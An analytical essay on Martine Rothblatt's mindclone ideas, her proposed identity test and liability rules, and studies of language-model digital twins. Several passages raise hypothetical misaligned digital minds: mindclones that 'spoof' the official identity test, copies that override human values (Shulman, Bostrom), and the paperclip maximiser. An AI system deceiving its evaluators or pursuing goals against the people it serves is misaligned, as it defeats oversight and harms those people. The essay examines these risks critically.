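# Martine Rothblatt on the dangers of mindclones and advanced AI

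## What is a mindclone, and where does Rothblatt discuss its dangers?

Martine Rothblatt is an American lawyer and entrepreneur who argues that people will be able to make conscious software copies of themselves. She calls such a copy a mindclone, regards it as the same person as the human it copies, and wants the law to recognise it. She began her career in satellite law, then created the radio service now known as SiriusXM, and in 1996 founded United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that she still heads. She does much of her work on software minds through the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation she launched in 2004. Its members hope to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology, and they see survival in software as one way to do so.

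### From mindfile to mindclone

A mindfile is a stored record of one person's words, images, memories, preferences and habits. If a woman named Ana had spent twenty years sending messages, posting photographs and leaving voice recordings for her family, these together would be her mindfile. Rothblatt thinks most people who use social media have started a mindfile without meaning to. WNYC's *Technology Exists That Can Mimic Human Consciousness* (2014), a radio interview with her, introduced such online traces as "essentially a back-up copy of your mind".

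A back-up does nothing until a program runs it. That program would be mindware, which does not yet exist in the sense Rothblatt intends. According to Hiscott in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, mindware first creates a program that thinks and feels as a human mind does, then sets that program's thinking and feeling, "like sliders in editing software", to match what it finds in the mindfile. From Ana's messages, it might infer that she forgives quickly and distrusts banks, and adjust the general-purpose mind to match. The result would be Ana's mindclone, which would know that it was a software counterpart of a biological person.

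Much of this mind, including its ability to feel or want anything, would come from whoever wrote the mindware. Ana's records would tune it, but no one knows how many records that would take. In 2009, one of Rothblatt's supporters, who was already building a mindfile on her CyBeRev project, told her that a workable mindclone would need data at rates "orders of magnitude higher" than the project's questions and answers could supply.

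Rothblatt uses a separate word, "beman", for a human-like software mind that is not a copy of any one person. A company would create a beman if it ran the same mindware with settings it invented or blended from thousands of people. Because no living human would be the same person as that software, Rothblatt's conclusions from Ana's relation to her copy would not automatically apply to it.

A mindclone also differs from a whole brain emulation, a proposed copy that engineers would make by scanning a brain and simulating it. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a simulation of a particular brain that would learn and respond as the original does, and presents it as beyond current technology. Rothblatt thinks large databases and clever software could instead do what a brain does without replicating the brain itself. In *Why Worry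 About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?* (2009), she compares this to flight, which engineers achieved with propellers and fixed wings, without building a bird.

An emulation, if it worked, would carry over whatever Ana's brain holds, including what she never told anyone. The mindclone shortcut uses only the records she left, so the mindware must fill the gaps with something. The comparison with flight is also imperfect, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground, while it is much harder to check whether a program is conscious, or is Ana.

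### Why Rothblatt counts Ana and her mindclone as one person

In *What Are Mindclones?* (2009), Rothblatt argues that identity is a pattern of thinking, and that a pattern can exist in more than one material. A woman at forty has different thoughts and memories than she had at fifteen, yet everyone counts her as the same person. Rothblatt sees no reason why an identity that survives those changes should not also survive a change of material. She thinks people who insist that a copy cannot be the same person are confusing the person with the body.

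Rothblatt expects that Ana and her mindclone would normally synchronise a common mindfile over fast links, so that each kept track of what the other had done. But she holds that they would remain one person even if they agreed to part and lived separately for years, much as a friend who returns from ten years in Ethiopia, and later from ten years in China, is recognisably the same friend.

Many readers did not accept this. In a comment on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' republication of Rothblatt's *What Are Mindclones?*, a molecular neurobiologist who signed as Athena pointed out that the original would still feel pain and the fear of death, however many copies existed. Rothblatt granted that the original would feel pain the copy did not, but answered that her present self does not feel last year's pain either. Another reader imagined the original and a perfect robotic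 replica in a room with a gunman who lets the original choose which of them dies. This reader thought the original would sacrifice the replica, which would show that they are separate. In a comment on her *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?*, Rothblatt wrote that she would be indifferent to the choice, though as a pacifist she would rather nobody died. She argued that preferring the original ignores the premise that the two are equivalent.

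These replies seem to establish less than Rothblatt needs. Last year's Ana and this year's Ana never meet. They cannot disagree about whom to marry, and neither can outlive the other as a mindclone can outlive its biological original, the living person from whose mindfile it came. The comparison with ageing shows that one person can change a great deal, but not that one person can be in two places with two separate streams of experience. The appeal to equivalence has a similar gap, because two things can be exactly alike and still be two. Somebody who already believes that a person just is a pattern will find Rothblatt's conclusion natural, but then the conclusion depends on that belief rather than on her replies.

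The dispute matters to the question of danger because Rothblatt draws a legal rule from it. She expects the law to treat a mindclone and its original as one entity, each answerable for the other's acts and holding the other's rights. She says people who make mindclones will accept a new responsibility, just as people who drive accept one that their walking ancestors never had. In doubtful cases, psychologists would testify about whether a mindclone really shares its original's identity. Under this rule, someone is always responsible for what a mindclone does, but Ana would have to answer for a fraud her mindclone committed at three in the morning.

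### BINA48

The best-known attempt to build something like a mindclone is BINA48, a talking robotic head and shoulders that Hanson Robotics made for Rothblatt and released in 2010. It has the face of her wife, Bina, who was 48 when the couple began the project. In a 2020 interview in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, Rothblatt described the aim as a digital copy of Bina's "basic personality with a lot of her memories and thoughts". She also called it a mixture of science and art, intended partly to interest girls in computer science.

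BINA48 could move its rubber face into 64 expressions, recognise frequent visitors through its cameras, hold a simple conversation and answer accurately about Bina's brother, but not consistently. The journalist Jon Ronson, who interviewed the robot in Vermont, reported that the talk "often descended into a crazed babble", with moments of real clarity in between. SXSW's *AI, Immortality and the Future of Selves*, a page about a talk Rothblatt gave in 2015, calls BINA48 a "mind clone". It does not meet Rothblatt's own definition, which requires a mindclone to be functionally equivalent to the person's mind, so it is better evidence of what she wanted to build than of how close she was to building it.

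### The 2009 forecast

Rothblatt did commit herself to dates. In *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?*, which she posted on 20 May 2009, she estimated that a new computer had 2/100,000 of the processing capability of a human mind. She then assumed steady doubling, following Moore's Law (in her version, the rule that information technology doubles its capability every one to two years). After *n* doublings the computer has

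2/100,000 × 2ⁿ

of a human mind. This passes one when 2ⁿ passes 50,000, between the fifteenth and sixteenth doublings. So the forecast needs sixteen doublings, and the date depends on how long each takes:

| Time for one doubling | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 24 | 2033 |
| 2 years | 32 | 2041 |

In words, she expected the first costly mindclones within ten to twenty years and a mass market within twenty to thirty.

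One reader objected that Rothblatt had underestimated the brain, because much of its processing happens inside neurons and across whole networks of them. She may have, but if computing power doubles steadily, even a thousandfold underestimate would require only ten more doublings, delaying the forecast by ten to twenty years. An error about software could be far worse. Rothblatt assumed that human-level software would arrive no later than the hardware, but admitted, "I cannot prove this premise", because no count of lines of code measures progress towards a mind. (The copy on the IEET's site lacks that admission.) The table is therefore a forecast of computing power, and mindclones would arrive on its schedule only if the software were ready in time.

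The earliest date, 2025, passed without a mindclone, but that year visitors to an event at the University of California, Los Angeles, could talk with a digital avatar of Rothblatt. Leibowitz, in *Humanizing AI through voice at UCLA Communication's 50th Anniversary*, explains that the company ElevenLabs supplied the avatar's AI-generated voice, and that the organisers wanted to examine how realism affects people's trust. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, describes a private example, in which a mother gave an AI clone her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she travelled. Programs like these are often called digital twins, which are language models that have data about a real person and answer as that person would.

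In 2009 Rothblatt conceded that computers conversed no better than a two-year-old, but she correctly predicted that chatbots would converse like adults within about the time it takes to put a child through school. Fluent imitation is only part of what she forecast, though, and the rest is disputed or does not yet exist. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposite view, as Osmar (2026) reports in *I Believe They're Already Conscious*. Even if Hinton is right, a conscious language model that can talk like Ana is still a long way from a functionally equivalent copy of her mind. The dates of 2033 and 2041 remain open.

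Rothblatt had become more cautious well before 2025. She told Ferriss that a digital copy who would "claim to be the original person" might appear in two or three decades, and certainly this century. This prediction sets a later date than her earlier one for a less demanding event, because a program can claim to be Ana without being her. In the same conversation, she said that futurists who promise digital people in ten, twenty or thirty years have probably over-promised, a criticism that also applies to her own table.

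### Where she discusses the dangers

Her fullest early account is the blog on which the two 2009 posts appeared. She planned it as answers to a hundred questions, and she addresses worries about mindclones from the start. In *What Are Mindclones?* she acknowledges that people may fear losing control of their lives to a copy, but replies that few people refuse to marry because they fear a joint bank account. Her book *Virtually Human: The Promise and Peril of Digital Immortality* followed in 2014, and Knowledge at Wharton published an interview with her about it. That September, in *Martine Rothblatt, Inventor Health Advances and Getting Past Impossible* (2014), an interviewer asked whether she ever considered the downside. She spoke of "the possibility of crazy software minds" and said that good software minds would be needed to catch the bad ones. In 2016 she took part in a public debate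 on AI.

The 2020 conversation with Ferriss is more about technology in general than about mindclones. Rothblatt said there that the right to make a technology comes with an obligation to get consent from anyone it could harm. Her examples were nuclear power stations and transplanting pig organs into people, where a regulator gives consent on the public's behalf.

A search found no extended statement by Rothblatt after 2020 on language models or the risks of advanced AI, though one may exist. The closest result was a machine-written profile on the page that carries *Martine Rothblatt, Inventor Health Advances and Getting Past Impossible*. It reports that in an April 2026 podcast she argued for embracing AI instead of suppressing it, and compared the relationship between humans and AI to that between humans and bacteria. The profile covers this in only one sentence, which is weak evidence.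 Her known views on AI risk therefore mostly date from before chatbots became fluent.

They also predate much of the present concern about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its makers and users did not intend. The standard example is an imaginary AI whose makers want paperclips and forget to tell it when to stop, so it destroys the world to make more. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi used this example at a Terasem colloquium in July 2025, according to the AI-generated summary in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025).

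A mindclone of Ana is meant to do whatever Ana would do, which is an unusually specific goal. A copy that started to want things Ana never wanted would be misaligned. If Ana were cruel, a perfect copy would also be cruel, and it would be working as its makers intended.

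## What could go wrong with a mindclone, and what safeguards does Rothblatt propose?

Ana could come to harm even if her mindclone worked properly, because somebody could steal her mindfile and use it to impersonate her.

Rothblatt has written little about the theft of mindfiles. In *Why Should We Give Human Rights to Mindclones?* (2010) she mentions identity theft, "cyberfraud" and phishing as crimes already common online, but only to illustrate a passage by the novelist Robert Heinlein about the outlaws who turn up on every frontier. She then moves on to slavery. A search of her posts, papers and interviews found no proposal for protecting a mindfile from thieves. She pays more attention to impostors. In *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) she asks how anyone would know whether a supposed mindclone is really its original, a mistake or "a pretender", and she proposes an official test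 of identity.

Rothblatt's view of copies made without permission is mostly implicit. In IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, a 2011 post, Rothblatt argues that people consent to a mindclone by asking for one, and that researchers may use a donated mindfile if the donor gave fully informed consent. It follows that copying someone without asking would be wrong, but Rothblatt proposes no penalty and does not say what should happen to the copy. In 2020, Ferriss described an episode of *Black Mirror* in which software recreates someone's partner from social media data, and asked how soon that might be convincing. Rothblatt discussed timing and whether such a copy would be sentient, but neither of them asked whether the partner had agreed.

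Thommy Eriksson, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, discussed the problem further in a 2022 interview with Bye in *IEEE XR Ethics*. He distinguishes an avatar, which its owner usually controls, from a virtual clone, which replicates a person's appearance and behaviour (and perhaps one day their memory) and which that person can lose control of, during life or after death. Rothblatt's favourite comparisons, such as marriage and the joint bank account, all involve somebody who chose the arrangement.

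Criminals already do a crude version of this. The FBI's report for 2025, the first to count AI-related scams separately, lists 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those figures cover every kind of AI-assisted fraud, not only voice cloning, but AARP mentions calls that use cloned voices to pretend a relative is in distress. To make such a call to Ana's mother, a scammer would need recordings of Ana but not a conscious copy of her.

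### The identity test

Rothblatt would not let a mindclone carry Ana's identity until a government records agency had received three things:

1. Ana swears that, for at least a year, the mindclone has shown her own mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. She also accepts that any reward or penalty the mindclone earns falls on her too.
2. The mindclone presents evidence that its mindfile was large enough, and its mindware good enough, to meet the agency's minimum standards.
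3. One or more psychologists confirm that the two share an identity, after spending perhaps an hour a week with them for at least a year. (Rothblatt thinks the agency "may well" require this, which is weaker than saying it must.)

A mindclone that passed would receive a digital identity card.

The year has a precedent in Rothblatt's own life. She told Bok in *Off the Cuff* that before her gender reassignment surgery she talked regularly for a year with two psychologists who did not know each other, and that both then wrote letters confirming that her gender was authentically female. She wants a similar "real life test" for software, and admits that a year is an arbitrary figure. *Mindclone Technoselves* defines the test as an examination of how strongly and persistently a person believes in some fundamental aspect of their consciousness.

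That definition suits her own case better than Ana's. A program could believe, strongly and persistently, that it is Ana, and be wrong. The psychologists would also have to judge the match, mostly from behaviour and conversation. Rothblatt concedes something close to this in *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011), where she writes that an original and a mindclone can each make only a "best guess" about what the other is thinking. She trusts such guesses because she already makes them about her wife and her mother, who have never shocked her. But her experience with them doesn't show that she could guess correctly about a mindclone that a stranger had built to fool her.

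Suppose a thief copies Ana's mindfile and runs it through his own mindware. In theory, the test handles this well. Ana will not swear to a copy she never wanted, so it gets no card and she is not responsible for what it does. The thief is, because Rothblatt makes whoever creates an uncertified mind responsible for it, as a parent is for a child. But the thief may not want a card. If he wants the copy to ring Ana's mother and ask for money, the lack of a card will stop him only if her mother asks to see one. The test would prevent fraud only if banks, employers and families routinely checked for cards.

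Ana might also be unable to get rid of the copy. If it has a human level of consciousness, Rothblatt's rules class it as a beman (a word she stretches here to cover failed mindclones), and ending a beman is murder. Ana would have to live alongside a different person who remembers her childhood. It is also unclear whether Rothblatt can call the copy a different person, because if identity is a pattern, as she holds, good enough software would be Ana whether or not Ana swore that it was.

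The test also doesn't obviously work when the original has died, because a living person has to do the swearing. Rothblatt (2012), in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, suggests that the law could cancel a revived person's death certificate or issue a new birth certificate, but does not say who would vouch for the match.

Now suppose the thief copies Ana's certified mindclone. The copy has the right mindfile and approved mindware, and it remembers the year of weekly interviews, so a psychologist who examined it the same day would have to conclude that it matched. If the identity card is just data stored with the rest of the mind, the thief has copied that too. The existence of two such programs would not by itself prove a crime, because Rothblatt's 2012 paper allows several versions of one person to share a legal identity.

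Under Rothblatt's rules, Ana could then be held responsible for what the duplicate does. The same paper offers one way out, a "no fault" separation modelled on divorce, which would let one version of a person cut itself off from a self-destructive one. But psychologists would first have to certify that the two have become different enough to be two people, and on the day of the theft they have not, because only control of the computer has changed. A faithful copy of Ana would presumably not want to rob her, so the thief would have to deceive it, threaten it or rewrite it, and only rewriting would quickly produce the kind of difference the psychologists are looking for. To catch the thief, the agency would need to track copies as well as compare minds, perhaps through a register of every authorised copy, but Rothblatt's test includes no such tracking.

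### When the mind comes out wrong

Even without a thief, the mindware may fail. Rothblatt opens *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* by noting that most cloned sheep are sickly and asking why mindclones should be any different. In *Why Would Mindclones Want Immortality?* (2010), she recalls that her friend Thomas Starzl, the transplant pioneer, did not want to risk an immortal version of himself turning out to be insane.

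Rothblatt would hold the maker of a mind responsible for it as a parent is for a child. Anyone who creates a humanly conscious mind that fails the identity test would have to look after it, and could be prosecuted for abandoning, neglecting or killing it. Deliberately creating a tortured mind could bring a claim for "wrongful life". If the mind does damage, its creator may be liable under civil or criminal law. A beman would become an adult only by meeting government standards, with as many as three psychologists vouching for it, whereas a human child becomes one automatically at eighteen. Some bemans would never qualify and would remain wards of their makers or the state. If a mind came from unapproved mindware but seemed to value its freedom, a panel of experts would decide its case. A beman oppressed by its creator could contact the panel over the web.

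Rothblatt compares making a mind like this to starting a fire on one's own land and hoping it spares the neighbourhood. She expects the risk to keep such mistakes rare, and it might if the liability falls on someone who can prevent them. But Ana orders the copy while a company writes the mindware, and Rothblatt refers only to "the person or organization" that created the mind. Ana cannot inspect the code, so holding her responsible as the parent would do little to improve it. Liability looks clearer after certification, because the original person answers for the mindclone. Yet in a later interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Rothblatt listed even this among the major questions lawyers would have to settle.

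A certified mindclone may also go wrong later, which Rothblatt likens to mental illness. Specialists in mindware would try to repair it, in a software hospital if necessary. In the worst cases, the original could have it ended, as long as it did not suffer. She argues that this would not be murder, because the mindclone is part of the original's identity, which lives on. Ending a beman would be murder, because a beman is somebody else. She admits it seems ironic to protect a failed copy more strictly than a good one, but points out that the law already treats a failed suicide attempt far more leniently than an attempt to kill one's baby.

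This argument is weakest in the case Rothblatt uses it for, a mindclone that has diverged from its original. The further it has diverged, the less plausible it is that the two are one person. Ana might think her mindclone is malfunctioning when, in its own view, it has changed its mind about her marriage. By Hiscott's account of Rothblatt's views, as many as half of all mindclones might eventually want to "divorce" their originals, and psychologists could then certify them as independent people. Ana may therefore end the mindclone while it counts as part of her but not once it is certified as a person, and nothing in the 2010 rules stops her from acting before the psychologists report.

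The rule also applies both ways. Rothblatt writes that an original may do with a mindclone "(and vice versa)" whatever people may do with themselves. Taken literally, this would let the mindclone arrange a painless death for Ana if she developed dementia, since their shared identity would survive. Rothblatt surely did not mean that, but she gives no reason to let an original do this to a mindclone while forbidding the reverse.

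She may have tightened the rule later. The Escapist's *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, a review of *Virtually Human*, reports that in the book she wants the penalties for deleting a mindclone to match those for abusing a mind in a human brain. The reviewer says she also asks whether a mindclone should ever overrule an original with Alzheimer's, but does not explore the question.

### Testing and approval

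Developers cannot test whether mindware produces healthy minds without creating some, and those minds cannot consent to the experiment beforehand. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, Rothblatt proposes that an ethics committee consent on their behalf, as parents do for a newborn. She also proposes that developers build the mind in four stages, so that there is nobody who could be hurt until the final stage.

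Developers would begin with reasoning alone, including moral reasoning, and run simulations until it matched that of the person they were copying. Next they would add emotions, pain and pleasure, but inside a "black box" with no self-awareness, so that instruments could register the feelings without anyone experiencing them. Third, they would add the person's memories and habits of thought. Finally, a "consciousness bridge" would join the three modules. In Rothblatt's view, a research subject would exist only from that point, and developers would need approval before switching the bridge on. At first they would connect a small part of each module for a short time, and they would ask to go further only if the subject had shown no pain or fear.

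Rothblatt models her safeguards on the drug trial, which she knows from running United Therapeutics. A company first gives a healthy volunteer a very small dose for a very short time, and increases it only as evidence of safety comes in. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency would have to approve mindware as safe and effective before anyone could legally sell it. The comparison works well for the gradual increase but not for consent, because a drug trial volunteer has agreed to take part and can leave.

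Rothblatt draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, as she presents him, holds that a being with no concept of itself can feel pain but cannot really suffer. She applies this to most animals too. Anyone who thinks that an injured dog suffers will suspect that the second stage could already be cruel, yet she would not require approval until after that stage.

The plan also assumes that engineers can build reasoning, feeling and identity separately and connect them later. Today's language models get their reasoning, their emotional language and their ability to take on a personality from the same training, so a cautious developer would have no separate parts to keep disconnected.

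Rothblatt concedes that her procedure would not catch everything. Some approved drugs turn out to have dangerous side effects that never appeared in the trials, and she expects the same of mindware, so she accepts that developers may create some tortured minds by accident. If their equipment showed a serious problem, she would have them promptly put the mind into a "sleep-mode". She also expects the first mindclones to have little or no formal protection, because regulators will not hold up work on what they regard as "just code". By the time mindclones have persuaded courts and the public that they are conscious, the early experiments will be over. This frank admission is damaging, because the safeguards would arrive after the riskiest tests, which developers carry out when they know least.

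Her plan would also allow mindclones sooner than bemans. She argues that Ana can consent to the creation of her own mindclone much as she could consent to plastic surgery, since any pain it felt would be Ana's pain. But if Ana and her mindclone are different people, Ana has consented to an experiment on someone else.

Rothblatt would have an agency examine mindclone software before it went on sale, whereas recent American legislation on digital copies relies on individual rights. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, giving Ana a claim against whoever copied hers. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Even this milder approach meets resistance, and in September Senator Cruz single-handedly blocked a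 bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### A faithful copy of a cruel person

Suppose the mindware works perfectly, but it copies Ana's great-uncle, who has bullied his family for fifty years. His mindclone bullies them too. He swears that the mindclone has his attitudes and values, the psychologists agree, and it receives its card. If the mindware had made the mindclone kinder, it would have matched him less closely and might not have received the card.

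The Escapist's reviewer complains that *Virtually Human* quickly dismisses the possibility that cruel or abusive people could live on as mindclones and continue to torment their victims. The reviewer writes that Rothblatt delights in the thought of a grandmother attending every family graduation but never considers that the technology would preserve a racist great-uncle equally well.

Hiscott, writing about the same book, reports that Rothblatt expects some mindclones to be psychopaths, serial killers and hackers, but thinks this should no more stop people from making mindclones than similar worries stop couples from having children. Rothblatt's fullest reply to this concern is in *Do We Need to Worry About Our Survival Versus the Mindclones?* (2010), published four years before the book. It accepts that too many people fail to appreciate how all conscious life is connected, and that their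 mindclones will share this fault. Rothblatt expects surgery on the mindware to cure some dangerous mindclones, and the police, helped by law-abiding mindclones, to deal with the rest. She argues that banning mindclones because of a few maniacs would be like banning humans for the same reason.

In the same post, she describes "evil genius" mindclones as ones that failed the official test, or "spoofed" it, because of their bad nature. This is hard to reconcile with the test she had published seven months earlier, which counts a bad nature against a mindclone only if the original does not share it. Because the great-uncle shared his copy's bad nature, the copy would not need to spoof that test.

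Her legal rule would help in one respect, because if the mindclone and its original are one person in law, a court order that keeps a violent man away from his family should bind both. But this covers only abusers whom a court has already dealt with, and offensive behavior at a family dinner is not a crime. The comparison with banning humans also leaves out how long a mindclone could last. The great-uncle's relatives can expect to outlive him but not his mindclone, and on Rothblatt's 2012 account there might be several copies of it.

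Rothblatt could add a test of character for mindclones, but no government requires a baby to pass one before it issues a birth certificate, and she would have to decide what to do with the mindclones that failed. Repairing them would not solve the problem, because a program that surgeons had made kind enough to pass would no longer be a faithful copy of the great-uncle.

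## Would a mind copied from a person keep human values?

Rothblatt's main reason for expecting mindclones to be safe is that they would think as people do. In *Do We Need to Worry About Our Survival Versus the Mindclones?* she asks how likely they would be to commit genocide against humanity. She finds the question easy, because mindclones would reason "precisely as would their biological originals". Most people reason ethically most of the time, and genocides are rare, so she concludes that mindclones are as unlikely to commit one as anybody else. The argument has three steps:

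1. Ana's mindfile records her values along with her memories and habits.
2. Mindware reproduces those values in software.
3. The mindclone therefore holds Ana's values and treats people as she would.

Rothblatt's definition makes the conclusion look safer than it is. *What Are Mindclones?* lists values among the things a mindclone shares with its original, so a program without Ana's values would not be her mindclone. But the definition can't tell us whether a particular program built from Ana's messages and photographs meets it. In another post on the IEET site, Rothblatt restates her view of identity as algebra, but she still assumes that the mindclone has Ana's memories and thought patterns. Engineers would have to build a program that has them.

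In the post on survival, Rothblatt also argues separately that developers will program mindclones to feel that their human family's happiness matters to their own, and to keep any lapse of reason well short of murder. If developers could do this, it would help even with the copy of a cruel person. But the safety would then come from the developers' skill, not from Ana. Developers would also need to know how to give software good values, which is the problem that copying a decent person was supposed to avoid.

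### From records to values

Rothblatt, in *What is Mindware?*, a 2009 post, explains how the software would get from records to a mind. It would link every symbol in Ana's mindfile, such as the word "apple", to the other things she connects with it, and give each link a positive or negative value and a probability. It would also score her on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If each score can be any whole number from −100 to +100, each trait has 201 possible scores, and the number of possible personalities is

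201⁵ = 328,080,401,001

or about forty for every person alive. Rothblatt thinks this makes a very good fit likely, just as more people find jeans that fit when a shop stocks more sizes.

A copy with enough settings to describe Ana could still have the wrong ones. The five traits also aren't values. Two people can be equally agreeable and conscientious and still disagree about whether a stranger's life matters as much as a cousin's.

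Where the mindfile has no data, mindware would interpolate, make "reasoned guesses" and import general information about Ana's culture. It might have to do this often, because people rarely write down what they would do with a stranger's lost wallet or with power over a country. Part of the mindclone's conscience would then rest on guesses about people like Ana. Mindware would run thousands of mock conversations and compare them with real ones from the mindfile until nobody could tell the copy from the original. This would show whether the mindclone talks like Ana, at least on the subjects she had talked about.

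### The Terasem experiment

Rothblatt did propose a way to test the idea in a 2012 paper in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The paper describes the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, which she expected to run for decades. Its hypothesis is that a sufficiently detailed mindfile, combined with future mindware, can produce a conscious analogue of the person. Expert psychologists would review the person's digitised interactions, and psychologists would interview software that draws on a database of them. The experimenters would then compare the two assessments.

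Rothblatt appears to have published no result of that comparison. In December 2025 Terasem was still publishing an article titled "Mindfile and Mindware: Where are we on the path?" She recommended defining the experiment's end point more precisely, which is necessary because two psychologists can give different accounts of the same living patient. The experiment is also meant to compare consciousness, which is harder to detect than values. Consciousness would not guarantee those values either, because a conscious program could remember Ana's childhood without caring about anyone in it.

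### What digital twins get right

There is more evidence about digital twins, which are much simpler than mindware but also start from a person's records. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They then put each transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The people and their twins answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the people answered them again two weeks later.

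The twins chose the same answer as their human 68.85% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the source of the widely repeated claim that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so the interviews clearly helped, although twins could get much of the score without them.

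The next large test was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of those people and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between human and twin by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave high answers tended to have twins that did too.

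| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random guessing gets 0.629. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts improved the correlation but did not significantly change accuracy. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the same model with no information than to those of the people they were imitating. This is roughly what one would expect if the software filled most gaps with general cultural information, as Rothblatt planned for mindware to do.

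The twins also erred in a consistent direction. They were more likely than their humans to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Some people might prefer such a twin to the original, but its values differ from the original's.

On attitudes, a better model with richer records has already reversed one of the failures that Peng and colleagues found in *Funhouse Mirrors*. Park and colleagues revised their paper in 2026 using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it both the interviews and survey answers. The twins' answers matched those of their own human 73% of the time and those of a twin with no personal information only 64% of the time, so they were more like the individual than like the generic model. People matched their own answers 80% of the time.

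*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and found that low average error did not show that a model had captured the individual. Most people are fairly close to average, so a model that guesses the average for everybody will usually be nearly right, but it will fail for the unusual people whose copies might cause the most trouble. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "lossy" by design, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

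### Saying and doing

A twin could match all of Ana's survey answers without behaving as she does. People describe themselves as they would like to be, or as they think an interviewer would like them to be, and they give up nothing by answering that way. If both Ana and her twin say they are generous, the twin has matched her self-description, but it might not spend money as she does.

Park and colleagues tested this with five economic games, played for real money. In one of them, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap between person and twin. In the 2026 version, twins given only demographic facts had an error of 0.27, and twins given surveys and two-hour interviews about the person's life had an error of 0.29. The difference was not significant, so the interviews did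 not improve predictions of what people would do with the money. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28.

People's own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21 and had a correlation of 0.90, so they were not choosing at random. The twins did not reproduce this stable pattern, and leaned more than the people did towards whatever choice earned the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. When they trained another model on the participants' own responses, the error fell to 0.24, but largely because the model gave almost everybody the same answer.

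These games involve small sums, and none of these twins is mindware. Future software might do much better, especially if it had records of what people did as well as what they said. But Rothblatt's argument depends on how mindclones would act, and the present evidence is weakest on behavior.

### Editing, copying, speed and power

Even if mindware overcomes all this and Ana's mindclone has her values on its first day, they might not last. Writers on whole brain emulation have considered this problem most carefully. An emulation would be more likely to inherit Ana's values, since it would not depend on what she had recorded, but it is a long way off. The show notes for the Prosthetic Gods podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud* list a simulated fruit-fly brain that makes a virtual body walk and groom itself.

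The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts part of Rothblatt's reasoning. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he writes that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit that person's motives, and might keep some of them even after being enhanced to be far more intelligent. But he warns that uploading, later operation or enhancement could easily corrupt them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he counts human motives as a possible advantage of developing emulations before other advanced AI. He also worries, however, that research on emulation would first produce software that uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person, which he thinks could be especially unsafe. Even if emulation succeeded, the world would still face fully artificial minds later.

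Enhancement is a real possibility because it is much of the attraction of uploading. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes loading a scanned brain into a computer and then enhancing it as one way for humans to match the speed of other machines. Rothblatt would allow smaller edits. In *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* she says that mindware must copy how a person forgets, and that anyone unhappy with the result could have a "cyberpsychologist" adjust it. Even a small edit like this could change how a mindclone behaves. Ana may forgive people quickly partly because she forgets what they did, so a mindclone that remembered every insult might have her principles and still treat her relatives very differently. One reader of *What is Mindware?* went further, predicting that people who could upload minds would immediately start to debug and upgrade them, and that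 the results would be alien and unpredictable.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about emulations that make many copies of themselves. Groups whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for the group could coordinate better than ordinary people, and competition would favour them. Shulman thinks such groups might help solve global problems but might also override human values. Almost nobody today is willing to be deleted so that a duplicate can work faster, so the minds that spread would be unusual even if every copy were perfect.

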